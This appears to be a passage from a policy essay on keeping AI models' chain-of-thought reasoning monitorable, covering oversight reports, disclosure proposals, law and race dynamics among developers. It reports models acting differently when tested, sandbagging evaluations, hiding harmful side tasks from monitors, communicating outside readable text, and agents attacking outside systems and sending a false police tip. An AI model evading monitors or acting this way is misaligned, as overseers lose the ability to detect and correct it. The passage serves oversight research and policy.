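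Companies also need to supervise the AI agents that write their code. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, describes the system OpenAI announced for this in March 2026. Another model reads each agent's full record, including all its chains of thought, within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and less than 0.1% of the company's internal coding traffic goes unmonitored. The monitor would probably miss many more problems if it saw only actions. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* points out that a review after the session can't stop an agent in the act. It mainly helps the company find and fix problems.

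Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, expects monitorability and control to become "a major bottleneck" for responsible developers quite soon. Carroll argues that the risk from a fixed amount of misalignment grows as models become more capable. If an agent does $100,000 of damage once in a million tasks, the expected cost is 10 cents per task. If a stronger agent does $100 million of damage just as rarely, the expected cost is $100 per task, which is probably far more than an efficient architecture could save. On this view, a company would be unable to use its strongest models for its most valuable work if it couldn't monitor them.

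Customer trust seems to be a weaker incentive. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that business customers objected when Google reduced the reasoning that Gemini showed them, a change that a Google product manager called "purely cosmetic". The article says this created an opening for open models that show all their reasoning. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI still gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, so customer complaints haven't been enough to change its policy. Customers who never see the raw reasoning would also struggle to notice if it became less informative.

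Self-interest is most likely to lead developers to keep readable designs when the efficiency gain from abandoning them is small and a misbehaving model would quickly harm its developer. Both conditions seem to hold for the coding agents that companies use internally. The pessimistic argument is stronger when the gain is large, when a company is behind and willing to gamble, or when the damage falls on others. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems as well as OpenAI's own.

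OpenAI's conduct with GPT-6 Astra fits both views. It reportedly limited the model's looping to protect written reasoning, but still released a less monitorable model. Developers have also had little practice in making sacrifices for readability, because chains of thought became standard for improving answers, and the readable text was a side effect.

### How likely is the loss of oversight?

The harm in the game depends on how much oversight would survive if written reasoning became less useful. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined this for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026). They interviewed 25 experts from frontier developers, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature, and identified more than 20 ways oversight could get worse.

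Some design changes affect the chain of thought, which some researchers consider the most informative signal at present. Models could do more of their reasoning internally, or move to architectures that never write it down. Other changes affect memory. Agents now keep notes and send messages in text, but future systems might store memories as activations or keep changing their weights between sessions. Tests before release become less reliable when models recognise them and behave differently, which is already happening. Tools for reading activations could also stop working if training gave models concepts that people don't have.

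Each pathway has a severity rating and a probability on a standard British government scale, where "likely" means 55% to 75%. The probability is the chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. Taylor, the lead author, writes that any single pathway is uncertain but that oversight as a whole is likely to degrade unless developers intervene. Both can be true. If 10 independent pathways each had a 15% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be $1-0.85^{10}$, or about 80%. Real pathways are not independent, though, and one failure need not disable the other oversight methods.

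These ratings are the judgement of five researchers, informed by interviews, so no single percentage should carry much weight. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the experts also disagreed about whether architectures that reason in activations will replace text-based ones, and whether monitoring actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. Both questions matter a great deal to the game. If monitoring and blocking were enough, an opaque design would do much less damage than the game assumes, and it would matter less whether companies kept readable ones.

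Taylor describes the present situation as "Not great, not terrible", because companies can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave. The report recommends that developers keep text-based reasoning and memory where possible. It also recommends that they forecast changes in the properties their safety arguments rely on, so that someone notices if an argument stops being valid.

### Promises without a test

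Several proposals would protect readability through shared norms. The best known is a July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. They signed as individuals, so the paper doesn't bind their employers. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model and consider them when making decisions about training and release. For example, a developer could return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training. A developer that released an architecture without monitorable reasoning would explain its decision in the system card.

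Outsiders can check whether a system card contains such results, but they can't easily verify the results or tell how much they influenced a decision. Korbak and colleagues also avoid asking for a firm commitment. They think some forms of training on the reasoning could plausibly make models much better aligned, and a strict rule might prevent this.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes the leading American developers, turned similar ideas into advice for its members. The Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequences of reasoning, until interpretability methods give similar insight.

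The condition greatly weakens the advice, since companies consider opaque architectures because they expect them to perform better. The Forum goes slightly further in one example, where a developer rejects a change that would make a model a little more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. But it also says that other considerations may override its recommendations, and it proposes no way to check what members do, so a company could adopt almost any architecture and still claim to have followed the advice.

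OpenAI makes a stronger promise in Astra's system card, which is to accept no further loss of monitoring beyond a limit without new evidence of alignment. But OpenAI hasn't published the limit, so nobody else can tell when the company has reached it. A testable version would name a set of tests, a minimum score and an outside evaluator. It would also have to specify what evidence could replace monitoring, because otherwise OpenAI could decide for itself whether it had met the limit's one exception.

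Pachocki wants company promises to develop into mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Tomek Korbak has said he would love frontier developers to commit jointly never to train a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable language model. Neither idea has yet become an enforceable agreement.

### Reports that outsiders could verify

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) focuses on verification. It asks companies to report the approximate opaque serial depth of their models, meaning the longest chain of steps that bypasses readable text. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood wants prototypes included partly because a company can abandon a design more easily before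 it has built a product on it.

An outside evaluator would verify the figures but wouldn't necessarily see the architecture. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough, if employees also had a way to report false statements to the evaluator. The company could publish its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method. This would improve on Pachocki's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4, because outsiders can't measure GPT-4 and have no independent confirmation of the comparison.

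Depth shows what a design might allow, so Redwood also asks for evidence of what models do. About every six months, outside experts would examine a company's unedited results and run their own experiments. In one kind of test, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. The evaluators would begin with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to hide the side task. The training matters because a model might otherwise do badly on the test deliberately.

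Redwood's last request is that each company publish a policy on architectures. The company would explain which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is still monitorable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly how much of its research effort goes into risky designs. Other companies would then have some warning before a rival released a risky design.

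In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose a broader set of reports. They want qualified outsiders to have access to raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture. Developers would also report how readable and faithful the reasoning is, how many harmful actions escape the monitor, and how much reading the reasoning improves the monitor. Davies and Bearman found that by mid-October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all fully reported the monitor's improvement but only partly reported the other items.

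Such reports give companies some assurance about their rivals, which could make restraint stable in the version of the game with two stable outcomes. They don't make an opaque design less profitable in the original version. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that publicity has limits. OpenAI was heavily criticized for Astra's reduced monitorability, but it had disclosed the problem and released the model anyway.

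Evaluators working inside a company could check more than readers of its published reports can. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that they test whether the chain of thought is still a reliable sign of harmful behaviour, and whether the company's monitors cover the traffic they are supposed to. Davies and Bearman note that several developers have already given METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning for a pilot risk assessment.

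### What the law could add

In Europe, some developers may already have to report on monitorability. According to Constantin, what the 2025 paper requested becomes a filing to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, under the EU's code of practice for such models. This account may overstate how specific the duty is. The summary in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning, cleaning the training data and releasing the model in stages as examples of safety measures that a developer can take when it finds a risk unacceptable.

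Signing the code is voluntary. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) notes that signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art measures, unless they can conclusively rule out a risk with less advanced measures, and that they should keep assessing whether their measures work. A signatory that relied on chain-of-thought monitoring would presumably have to explain to the AI Office what it would do if the monitoring stopped working. Having to explain this puts some pressure on the signatory to keep the monitoring working, but much less than a requirement to keep a particular kind of architecture would.

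In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make a different legal argument, that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability and that progress in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise models. They cite a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents attacked outside systems. In one, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

Readable reasoning would matter in a lawsuit over such an incident. To decide who is responsible, a court may need to know whether the agent followed its user's instructions, misunderstood them or pursued some aim of its own. The agent's actions alone may be consistent with all three.

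In the game, making an opaque company pay for harm to the public is enough to keep both companies readable. Liability is weaker in practice. A company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, so it has little reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. An opaque model also leaves less evidence, which could make it harder to prove that its developer was at fault. A court could respond by presuming fault when a company had chosen a design that destroyed the evidence. Opacity would then hurt the company's defense instead of helping it, but this rule would also punish some companies for accidents they couldn't have prevented.

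### Trade secrets and loopholes

Companies have real reasons to keep architectures and raw reasoning secret. Rivals can train their own models on the reasoning, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argues that publishing technical advances helps others catch up, so only an extraordinary public interest can justify a disclosure. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic generally seeks to share architectural information with outside evaluators if it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but sees a high risk of leaks.

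Disclosing a single depth figure reveals much less than disclosing a design, but it can still help rivals. If a company's best model suddenly became four times as deep, rivals would learn that adding depth had probably worked. Companies could reduce this problem by reporting the figure to a trusted evaluator and making only rough ranges public, but this would give rivals less assurance.

Companies may also be tempted to meet any threshold while ignoring its purpose. Redwood notes that agents could communicate without text by exchanging part of their stored attention records, which would add little to their measured depth. A limit that allowed each model to be 20% deeper than the last could also fail, because a company with four releases a year could double its models' depth in a year ($1.2^4\approx2.07$). Setting the limit relative to a fixed model would prevent this.

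Davies and Bearman try to make gaming harder by specifying what to report and leaving the choice of test to the developer. Developers can then adopt better tests as they appear, but they can also choose the tests on which they look best. This freedom also conflicts with Davies and Bearman's aim of making results comparable, since they complain that every company now measures differently. A sensible compromise would be a few common tests, plus some that the evaluator chooses and the company doesn't see beforehand.

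### Rivals outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies to keep readable designs wouldn't bind a developer in China or a new company that never signed. How much this matters depends on how far behind the outsider is and how much less efficient the readable designs are. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, companies with a one-year lead could accept a twofold efficiency loss and stay ahead, but a tenfold loss would put them about a year behind.

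Outsiders who publish their weights are at least easy to check, since anyone can calculate the depth of an open model. Closed models from another country are harder to check. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building ways to verify now, before they know whether they will need an agreement. The companion post describes a deal between the United States and China as difficult but possible, provided both see chain-of-thought monitoring as important for safety and in their own interest.

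The same post warns that a temporary agreement could also make things worse. If it collapsed, companies might all apply huge amounts of compute to the newly permitted architectures at once. Capabilities could then jump, leaving little time to develop new methods of oversight. The post still leans towards preserving readable reasoning, because even a few more years of it would help researchers study models and use them more safely.

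Achiam objects more fundamentally that chain-of-thought monitoring is too fragile to organise the industry around. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replies that the eventual failure of monitoring is a poor reason to break it early, while it is useful and has no replacement. Shavit's argument is convincing as long as companies also work on a replacement, but Achiam's objection holds for any company that treats the agreement as a reason not to develop one.

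### Could a rumour start the race?

When reports of Astra's architecture appeared, Pachocki said that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". The version of the game with two stable outcomes shows how this could happen. Suppose company A thinks there is a probability $q$ that B has gone opaque. If A stays readable, it expects to earn $10(1-q)+5q=10-5q$. If it goes opaque, it expects $9(1-q)+7q=9-2q$. Going opaque is better when

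$$9-2q>10-5q,\quad\text{or}\quad q>\tfrac13.$$

A false report that raised A's estimate from 10% to 50% would therefore make A switch, even if B had never considered an opaque design. B would then have a good reason to follow.

Public alarm also raises the reputational penalty for going opaque, and in this game only that penalty keeps both companies readable. If it were 5 instead of 3, A would stay readable until it thought the probability was above 60%. Critics were therefore not necessarily wrong to speak up about Astra. The alarm probably had both effects, and nobody has measured which was larger.

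Verified reports would help most when the rumour is false. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, cited the Astra episode as a reason for regular audits of AI companies, because people were arguing about a technical question on social media with almost no reliable information. If the rumour is true, however, an audit would confirm that a rival has adopted an opaque design and remove other developers' last reason to wait before doing the same. Reports on prototypes could reduce this danger, because other companies and governments could respond while the developer still had time to change its plans.
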